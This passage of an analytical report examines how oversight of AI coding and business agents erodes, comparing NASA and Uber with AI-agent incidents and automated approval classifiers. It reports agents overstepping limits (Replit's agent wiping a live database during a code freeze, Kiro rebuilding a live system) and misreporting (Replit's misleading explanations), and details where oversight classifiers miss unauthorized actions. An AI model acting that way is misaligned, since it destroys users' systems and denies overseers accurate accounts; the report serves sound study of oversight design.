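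Rasmussen's other examples include the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. This choice of cases is a weakness, because companies that drift towards danger and correct themselves in time don't end up in court reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation, reproduces the drift he described, so the model is at least consistent, but it can't measure how often real companies drift.

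Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, safety campaigns and wider safety margins. A campaign counters the pressure to save money and effort only while it lasts, and people tend to adapt to a wider margin until they have used it up. He thought it more promising to show people how close they are to the boundary of safe work and to let them practise working near it. The refund reviewer can't know how close she is, because nobody tells her how many errors she misses.

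### One operator instead of two

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had openly removed one human check a few months before the crash and was neglecting another.

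Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In September and October, Uber combined the two jobs because a new tablet made note-taking simpler. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. The remaining operator had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

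The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the time looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and called prolonged distraction like hers "a typical effect of automation complacency".

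Uber could have discovered this sooner. It banned phones at the wheel, and a camera in each car filmed the operator. But supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched this operator's videos. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

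Even with so little checking, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. So it had evidence that some operators stopped watching the road, yet in the same period it removed the colleague who might have noticed. Uber seems to have treated each violation as one employee's misconduct, whereas Google, after seeing similar behaviour in its own trial, stopped relying on people to monitor the car.

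The second operator was only one of several protections that Uber had removed or limited.

| Protection | Before the crash | Reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's built-in emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | Possible radar interference | Stays on |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Held back for one second, and not used just to soften an impact | To avoid braking for false alarms and let the operator take over | Brakes without the delay, even if only to soften an impact |
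| Second operator | Removed in autumn 2017 | Simpler note-taking, more test cars | Restored |
| Review of cabin video | Rarely done | None given | Camera alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor |

This fits Rasmussen's model well. Uber's engineers had a technical reason to switch off Volvo's braking, and its managers had a business reason to put one person in each car. Both decisions made the company more dependent on an operator nobody was watching. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also acted as its safety manager, so the same person was responsible for getting the testing done and for deciding whether it was safe.

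A second operator might not have prevented the crash, since that person's main task was to look at a laptop. But the NTSB saw the second operator as a possible lookout whose presence could also remind the driver of her responsibilities. The driver probably would not have streamed a show with a colleague beside her. The NTSB also listed causes unrelated to Uber's checks, including Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs.

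### The same warning about AI agents

Security researcher Johann Rehberger believes that AI companies and their customers are repeating NASA's mistake. In the essay that Willison quoted and recommended in December 2025, he describes "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline. Because the systems keep working, teams stop questioning the shortcuts and eventually forget why the protections existed. He blames competition and the wish to save money. As an example, he points out that vendors warn users to double-check a chatbot's answers while selling them agents that act on such answers.

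Rehberger's account is closer to Rasmussen's than to Vaughan's. The teams he describes skip precautions, whereas NASA's engineers investigated each damaged ring and wrote up their reasons for accepting the damage. A company could avoid every shortcut on his list and still go wrong as NASA did, by analysing each problem carefully and accepting slightly more risk each time. Rehberger supports his argument with demonstrated attacks and agents' mistakes, such as formatting hard drives. These examples make the danger plausible, but they don't show how any one company's standards changed.

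Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave a talk about normalization of deviance in 2017. In June 2026 he applied the idea to people who approve agents' actions. He predicted that they would do a good job, then an okay one, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He compares them to emergency room staff who jump at every alarm on their first day but, after enough false alarms, stop responding until a patient is harmed.

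Brandwine's example is mainly about individual complacency. The hospital never decided that staff could ignore alarms, and most of the alarms were false. At NASA, the damage was real, and the organization officially accepted it. The two problems need different remedies. Fewer and better prompts might help a reviewer who has stopped reading them, but they won't help if her managers have read the reports and decided that the errors are normal.

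Brandwine concludes that companies should use human approval only where they absolutely need it. The Next Web reports that Amazon instead holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. But if organizations become less careful when nothing goes wrong, they can neglect whatever replaces approval too. Uber's cabin cameras didn't interrupt anyone's work, but supervisors still seldom watched the recordings.

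### When a looser rule is not deviance

A good objection is that a company is using staged escalation as intended when it openly loosens a rule because it has evidence that the rule is no longer needed. If every removed check counted as deviance, no company could learn that a machine was reliable. NASA's engineers were also following normal engineering practice, since people who build something new have to learn from how it performs and adjust their rules.

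An organization can identify the worst cases by asking whether someone with authority decided on the change, whether they recorded it with their reasons, and whether the organization can reverse it. When the refund shop skips its Friday audits because everyone is busy, the answer to the first two questions is no. The shop can answer yes to all three if it replaces approvals with audits after reviewing the agent's record.

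But NASA would have passed the first two easily. Before each flight, it decided to accept the damage in a formal, heavily documented review. It also had the power to stop launches, and did so for other faults. A company would need to ask two harder questions to catch a case like this.

One factor is whether the organization compares each step with its original standard or only with the previous step. Suppose the refund shop starts with an error rate of 1% and approves each new step if the rate has risen by no more than a fifth since the last one. After ten steps it could be accepting an error rate of 6.2%, although no single review would have shown a large increase. If it instead allowed a rise of no more than a fifth above the original 1%, it would refuse the second step, when the rate reached 1.44%.

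It also needs to ask whether its evidence could have led to the opposite decision. A reviewer who approves out of habit will report few errors however many there are, and Uber's operator would have had a clean record even with lapses, because apparently nobody watched the operator's videos. Evidence is more convincing if someone looked for failures in a way that would have found them.

The table applies these questions to NASA and Uber and to three changes involving AI agents. In the Cursor case, which comes from the accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user turned off the coding tool's deletion protection to clear up duplicate files.

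| Change | Who decided | Could the evidence have counted against it? | Compared with the original standard? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA flies with eroded seals | Formal review before each launch | Partly, but reviewers relied on the engineers' own analysis | No, with damage already accepted | Available, but NASA demanded strong data to use it |
| Uber removes the second operator | Management | Barely, since supervisors seldom watched the videos | No sign of it | Used nine months after the death |
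| Refund shop stops auditing | Nobody | No evidence collected | No | Easy, if anyone notices |
| Cursor user turns off deletion protection | The user, for one job | No evidence needed for that job | No | Available, but unused before the next job |
| Anthropic makes auto mode the default | The company, publicly | Yes, a trial with planted commands | Yes, with human approval | Users can return to approving actions |

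Anthropic's decision does best on these questions, because before replacing the people who checked commands, the company measured how many dangerous ones they had been stopping. The decision could still be a mistake, since Anthropic paid for the trial and sells the product. The answers show whether a company could have learned that it was wrong, but not whether its decision will turn out well.

A change can also be sound at first and become unsound later. Turning off Cursor's deletion protection would have been a sound decision if the protection had come back on when the job ended, but it was still off when the agent deleted most of the project. Many of Rehberger's "temporary" shortcuts probably also begin as sensible exceptions that nobody later reverses.

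### A deleted database and a missing count

The best-known accident with an AI agent in 2025 involved Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Abigail Wall's *Five Events That Made AI Agents Real* (INFORMS, 2026) recounts that the agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also created thousands of fake users and then gave misleading explanations.

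The agent evidently had permission to change the live database. The freeze failed as a check because it was only an instruction to everyone to leave the system alone, and the agent could still make changes. Someone had clearly decided on the freeze, but Wall doesn't mention whether anyone had also decided that the agent should keep its access during it. The misleading explanations made the problem worse, because a person who relies on an agent's account of its work can't tell what needs repairing.

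According to Wall, people at other companies began to use "Replit" as shorthand for a set of precautions that includes starting in a sandbox, giving the agent as few permissions as possible, requiring explicit approval before it destroys anything, and keeping good records. This suggests that one company's accident can restore caution at others. But Wall works for Runloop.AI, which sells infrastructure for agents, and she describes what people said in meetings, which may differ from what their companies changed.

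Brandwine describes a similar danger with no attacker involved. An agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and rebuilding it. An employee who approves "upgrade the database" may have had nothing like this in mind, so even an open, recorded decision can permit more than the person intended.

Accidents like these prove that a failure is possible, but the reports don't include how many times nothing went wrong. One wiped database in 2,000 jobs would be a reason to withdraw the agent from that kind of work, whereas one in 20 million might compare well with human engineers. Dramatic accidents are also more likely to be reported publicly. A refund agent that slowly overpays customers is unlikely to make the news, although it could cost more.

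Uber's crash is an exception, because the NTSB reports that its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Even with no deaths on those trips, the rule of three would have excluded only rates above about one death in 17,000 trips. Trips with two people in the car were also weak evidence of how safe it would be with one, so this record didn't justify removing the second operator.

The data on tests before launch have a similar gap. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test their AI before release said that, in the previous year, at least one agent or other AI feature had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey doesn't include the number that passed and worked well. A company that has released 200 features is much more likely to have had one such failure than a company that has released two, even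 if it tests more carefully.

### Do companies put checks back?

Uber cut back its testing sharply after the crash. It stopped all tests on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45. Each car again carried two people, and the second was now explicitly responsible for watching the road as well as taking notes. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera triggered a chime and a report to a supervisor.

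Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and set up a safety department separate from the teams developing the technology. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. They show that an organization can quickly reverse a step-by-step increase in autonomy when it has to. But the 18 phone violations had not led Uber to do so, and it acted only after someone had died and it faced a federal investigation.

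NASA's recovery shows that restored checks can weaken again. After Challenger, NASA reassigned the managers responsible or let them retire early, tracked faults more systematically and included engineers at every level of its launch reviews. The presidential commission had also called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each centre still reported to that centre's director and still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

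Other improvements disappeared over the years, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept these strikes as it had accepted eroded seals. Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, attributes the repeated mistake to causes that the first round of changes had left in place, including schedule pressure.

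She also criticizes the commission for focusing on individual managers. If an organization replaces the people who made a bad decision but keeps the conditions they worked in, their successors are likely to decide the same way. For example, when a refund reviewer misses an expensive error, the shop can retrain her, but if it still assigns her 1,000 requests a week, the next reviewer will have the same problem.

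VentureBeat's surveys provide some evidence that companies become more cautious about AI agents before having a disaster of their own. Among respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes to live software fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

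The surveys don't show that any company restored a check it had removed. The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed some low-risk changes without review and the 24% who were building towards it within a year. A company that cancelled its plans would have lowered the total without changing what its agents could already do. Plumb also points out that the survey doesn't show why respondents had become more cautious.

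Another problem is that each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Of the 140 August respondents, about 118 came from organizations that use autonomous agents. More of the August group made the final decisions about buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but this can't explain the fall, because the share among these decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%.

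The two groups may have differed in other ways, though. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which seems too fast to be explained by new adoption. If much of that rise came from a change in respondents, some of the new caution could have too. A third survey with the same questions would help, especially if it followed the same companies.

Respondents' spending plans barely changed, even though their views on approval did. In August, 30% expected their biggest increase in reliability spending to go to human review, compared with 31% in July. If companies keep or restore approvals without paying for more reviewers, each reviewer will have less time per action as agents produce more work.

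## Can automated checks take over from human approval?

Automated checks can take over approvals that people give mostly by habit, and will probably catch more dangerous actions than those people did. They do much worse when the right decision depends on a rule nobody has given them. Limits on what an agent can reach, such as a sandbox or a spending cap, work even when nobody is paying attention, but they stop only what somebody thought to exclude. People still have to review the automated checks and decide what to do when the checks block an action.

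### The case against approving every action

Long tasks provide the best argument for replacing approvals. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by AWS chief executive Matt Garman that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. (The exact figure is 37%, if errors are independent.) Suppose a person approves each step and catches 13.6% of the errors, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The chance of an error-free run rises only to 42%. If the person catches 90% of the errors, the chance rises to 90%, but at 16 seconds per approval, that one task would take almost four and a half hours of the person's time.

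Approval prompts can also lead people to remove other protections, as many users of Claude Code have done. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same response among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some users switched to a mode with no enforced limits, and a sizable minority within OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". A company that insists on prompts may therefore end up with neither careful approval nor firm limits. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or annoyed, and it is cheap enough to run on hundreds of actions a day.

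Supporters of this change also want to clarify who is responsible. The Next Web reports that IBM has called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that keeping humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". An employee who clicks "approve" on one step seldom chose the agent, its tools or its permissions, and whoever did has more power to prevent an accident.

### How auto mode decides

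Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that automatically checks only some of an agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

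The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and leaves out tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

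More than 20 default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logs or sending internal data outside the company. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help her. For example, if she asks the agent to "clean up old branches", auto mode should stop it from deleting branches (versions of the code) on a shared server, because she may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

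When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it shuts down.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the equivalent for Codex, lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and sends only requests to go beyond it to an automated reviewer. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Codex stops after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

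### How many dangerous actions get through

Published miss rates for these reviewers range from under 1% to more than 90%, and the type of test explains much of the difference. Most of the low figures come from the companies that sell the agents. The high figures come from two independent studies that used the same set of 128 requests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack auto mode and then retest it.

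| Test | Type of case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of benign actions |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that overreached | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 (Codex) | Artificial prompt injections meant to leak data or run an attacker's code | Missed 0.7% |
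| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 (Codex) | Artificial cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, August 2026 | Artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions from 128 ambiguous requests | Missed 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Actions from the same requests, newer version | Missed 54% |

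The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures, because it comes from real actions by agents that were trying to help. But with about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the miss rate may be a little lower than it would be on new cases.

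In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic could have caught more by accepting more interruptions. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of benign ones. At that rate, an agent taking only benign actions would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Accepting more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions suits routine coding better than work where one miss could be a disaster, and Anthropic warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

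Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

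Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning people to modes, so the two groups may have done different work. Some engineers, such as Kunsman at Gusto, approve actions by hand because they are working on live systems, where mistakes are more likely to be serious.

Flagging could also create a gap where none exists. Suppose 63 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag them all. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm will be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. The same problems could hide a larger advantage for auto mode. The comparison shows that manual approval often failed to stop serious harm, but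 not how much of that harm auto mode would have prevented.

### When nobody has stated the rule

Ji and colleagues made their 128 requests deliberately ambiguous. Each asked a coding agent to do an ordinary job, such as cancelling a task or deleting old files, without fully specifying which task or files. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones. More than a third of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions the classifier did assess, it still missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't think the results contradict each other.

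Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. The automated reviewers missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the reviewers, because each assessed only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the unauthorized actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

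In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only her own files, but she hadn't said so. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. The benchmark therefore mostly tested whether a reviewer could guess unstated limits, whereas in Anthropic's test an employee or a later check had recognized each action as overreach.

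When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8% in Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% in Codex, and from 80% to 20% in Qwen Code. The reviewers also blocked fewer authorized actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. Without the rules, stronger models and more background information had not reliably reduced the misses.

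These results are probably better than a company could expect, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key. A real user may forget a rule or describe it badly. Suppose the manager of the refund shop tells the agent to refund everyone whose parcel was late on Tuesday. If she forgets that wholesale customers have a separate contract, neither the agent nor its automated reviewer has any reason to leave them out.

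An attentive person has an advantage here because she may know the rule even if she never wrote it down. But to apply it, she needs to see that the refund is going to a wholesale customer, and a prompt with only an amount and a reason won't show her that.

### Limits that need nobody's attention

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, and it applies those limits to every command, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and blocks the agent from unwanted internet destinations, according to *Running Codex safely*.

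But someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability, and many useful jobs require access to something outside it. The refund agent has to reach the payment system, so a sandbox can't stop it from paying the wrong customer. A $2,000 daily cap enforced by the payment system would limit each day's loss to that amount, even if the agent, its automated reviewer and the employee were all wrong.

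A company can also let the agent act and then undo any damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs each command and records what changed. A separate model then judges the changes and either keeps them or restores the copy. This reveals harm that isn't visible in the command itself. For example, a standard command for clearing temporary files can also delete a project's source code if the project is configured that way.

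Of 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. But Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the 14.8% doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. In a fairer comparison, they replaced only the classifier in Claude Code with Caper, and the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. In a second set of tasks, each dangerous command had a harmless counterpart with identical wording. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it couldn't see the effects and 1.0% when it could.

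Undo can't recall anything that has left the sandbox. Another system that Wu and colleagues tested let the agent review and reverse its changes afterwards. Harm still occurred in 21.2% of the 682 tasks, no better than with no approval, partly because a password can't be made secret again once the agent has sent it. A company can restore a deleted file from a copy, but emails and payments need limits that apply before they are sent.

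### Amazon's alternative

Amazon wants to attach such limits to the agent's own identity. An opinion column in SC Media describes an accident in December 2025 that shows why. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, asked to fix a minor bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing 13 hours of downtime. Kiro had inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer who deployed it, and Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

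AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises companies to give agents separate identities, with only the permissions their work requires, so that they can't take over a person's permissions. Amazon's own logs record actions in the form "this agent did this on behalf of Eric", and whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Amazon forbids all agents from taking some destructive actions and gives each agent a maximum set of permissions, which it narrows further for the task at hand. Under such limits, the refund shop's agent could pay refunds but not change a customer's bank details, even if the employee who set it up can do both.

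Amazon also sells tools for automated checks. Its *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced fixed rules that operate outside the agent's code. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, describes a newer service that turns plain-language policies into such rules and looks for gaps and conflicts between them. Unlike a classifier, a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. But someone has to write the policy first, and software probably can't supply a rule the company has never put into words.

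Naming a person responsible for an agent gives that person a reason to restrict it before deploying it, but doesn't stop a bad action by itself. The person also needs the authority and time to restrict the agent. If the refund shop makes one manager responsible for 40 agents she can't keep track of, having her name in the log protects the shop no better than having the reviewer's name on 1,000 approvals given out of habit.

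Amazon itself hasn't given up human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company required more reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. The requirement is compatible with Amazon's argument against approving single actions, because a senior engineer who reviews a finished change sees much more than one command. But it suggests that identities and permissions were not enough on their own.

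### Who checks the automated reviewer?

Most evaluation of these reviewers currently comes from the companies that sell them. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often OpenAI's reviewer rejects requests, how much delay it causes and how often users overrule it, and OpenAI has people and AI systems attack it to find weaknesses. Wrong approvals are harder to measure than delays and wrong rejections because they may never come to light, whereas a developer who is wrongly blocked notices immediately and may complain. This imbalance puts pressure on the company to make the reviewer more lenient.

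The model behind an automated reviewer can also change. Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in its March test and on Sonnet 5 when Yang and colleagues tested it, so the earlier error rates may no longer apply. Changes in the agents matter too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

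A company may end up with an automated reviewer without choosing one. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan. Anthropic said it would email administrators at large customers before changing their default. If nobody acts on that email, a software update moves the company up a level of automation.

None of these tests measured whether people check finished work less carefully once they have an automated reviewer. People with a reviewer probably also let agents do more. As a rough guide, if people miss 86% of overreaching actions and the reviewer misses 17%, an agent would have to attempt about five times as many for the same number to get through. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, so extra work alone seems unlikely to cancel the benefit. The calculation is much less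 favourable for users who already caught most mistakes, or when nobody has stated a request's limits.

Someone also has to review the actions the classifier blocks. If an agent overreaches in one action out of 1,000, then at Anthropic's March error rates, the classifier would block about eight overreaching actions and about 40 harmless ones in every 10,000 actions. Five in six blocks would be false alarms, so an employee who reviews them all could easily become as careless as she was with permission prompts.

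If nobody reads the records of blocked actions, the company loses some of its best evidence about what its agents try to do. In one session at Anthropic, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. A manager who looked only at finished work might never hear of such an attempt, because the agent often finds a safer route and completes the task. OpenAI stores session records on the user's computer and suggests asking Codex to analyse them. If users do that, a model reads the blocks as well.

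An agent may have been working alone for hours before repeated blocks from an automated reviewer return it to a person. That person then has to judge an action the reviewer has just refused, in a task they haven't been following.

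## Which ways of raising autonomy keep oversight effective?

A company can probably keep oversight effective for longer if its reviewers regularly do some of the work by hand and see the evidence behind each action they approve. It also has to test the reviewers to know whether either measure is working. Researchers have tried both measures on people, but only in small groups and for an hour or two at most. Nobody has tested most of the other proposals on people who oversee AI agents. Neither the EU nor Singapore requires companies to prove that their reviewers catch errors.

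### Doing some of the work by hand

The best-known laboratory remedy for complacency is to give people the automated task back for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used nearly the same flight simulator tasks as the earlier complacency experiments, over three 30-minute sessions. In the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the software's failures.

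In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the software resumed. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures took over. The control groups left the software on throughout. Both groups with a period of manual work then caught significantly more failures than before. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day.

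The timing of manual control and assistance seems to matter. In a later simulation with 24 pilots, some took over the gauges from the software during a quiet phase of the flight and got help with steering during the busy phases. They caught more failures, even after the software took the gauges back. Pilots who got the same two measures at the opposite times did no better than pilots who got neither.

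*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) describes switching back and forth as a problematic long-term strategy because people lose something at each hand-over. An engineer who took over a half-finished database change would lose a lot, but the refund reviewer would lose little because her cases are short and separate. She could decide 50 refunds a week by opening the order record and writing down her answer before she sees the agent's recommendation.

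Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of "pre-commitment" because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. It would also give the shop a record of disagreements between the employee and the agent, including cases where the agent's summary would have misled her.

### Letting trainees meet failures

Another remedy is to let people experience the software's mistakes during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the software miss faults, while the others were only told that it might.

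Those who had seen it happen monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults that the software had missed. But they checked the software's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias.

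Learning about one kind of failure apparently didn't make people more careful about another. A refund reviewer who has seen the agent overlook duplicate claims may start looking for duplicates, yet still accept its misreading of the returns policy. Her training should therefore include every kind of mistake the shop knows about, particularly confident wrong recommendations, since she will mostly face those.

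### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose testing the people who oversee agents with planted errors, much as airports test security staff with fake threats. Airport software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she noticed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a company give overseers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining.

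Planting errors is mainly a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but it may also help them catch more. In the experiment with silent programming defects, people found more defects after learning what they had missed. Both benefits may not last at work, where reviewers might learn to recognize the planted cases. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer could catch every duplicate claim and still miss a new kind of fraud.

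Other measures take less work but are harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each could be a sign of complacency. But reviews also get shorter as people become more skilled, and disagreements become rarer as the agent improves. Planted errors can separate these explanations because the right answer is known.

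All such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to judge employees' performance. It could also stop working if people aim for the measure itself. For example, a reviewer who knows her manager tracks review times can leave each case open for another minute without reading it.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

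The November 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the most direct test of what an approval screen should show. They compared four screens, testing each on a separate group of 20 volunteers.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
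| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's original restriction word for word, with a description of what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the example of the auditor who was supposed to get only totals, the description was that the file contained full invoice rows. This wasn't labeled a violation, so the participant still had to compare the file's contents with the restriction. She could also open the log entries behind the description.

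Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the action's consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the screen that did this performed 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen.

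The better screens also made people reject more safe actions. Suppose the refund shop's reviewer behaved like these volunteers and the agent made 20 errors in 1,000 proposals. With the last screen, the reviewer would stop about six more wrong refunds a week than with the short description, but would also turn down about 57 more correct ones. A real reviewer would probably turn down fewer correct refunds than that, because half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. When errors are rare, approving out of habit becomes the bigger danger, and the experiment was too short to test that.

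A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but increased their false confidence. In their own study, participants were slightly better at judging when they were right, but they saw only accurate consequences. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice an inaccurate one.

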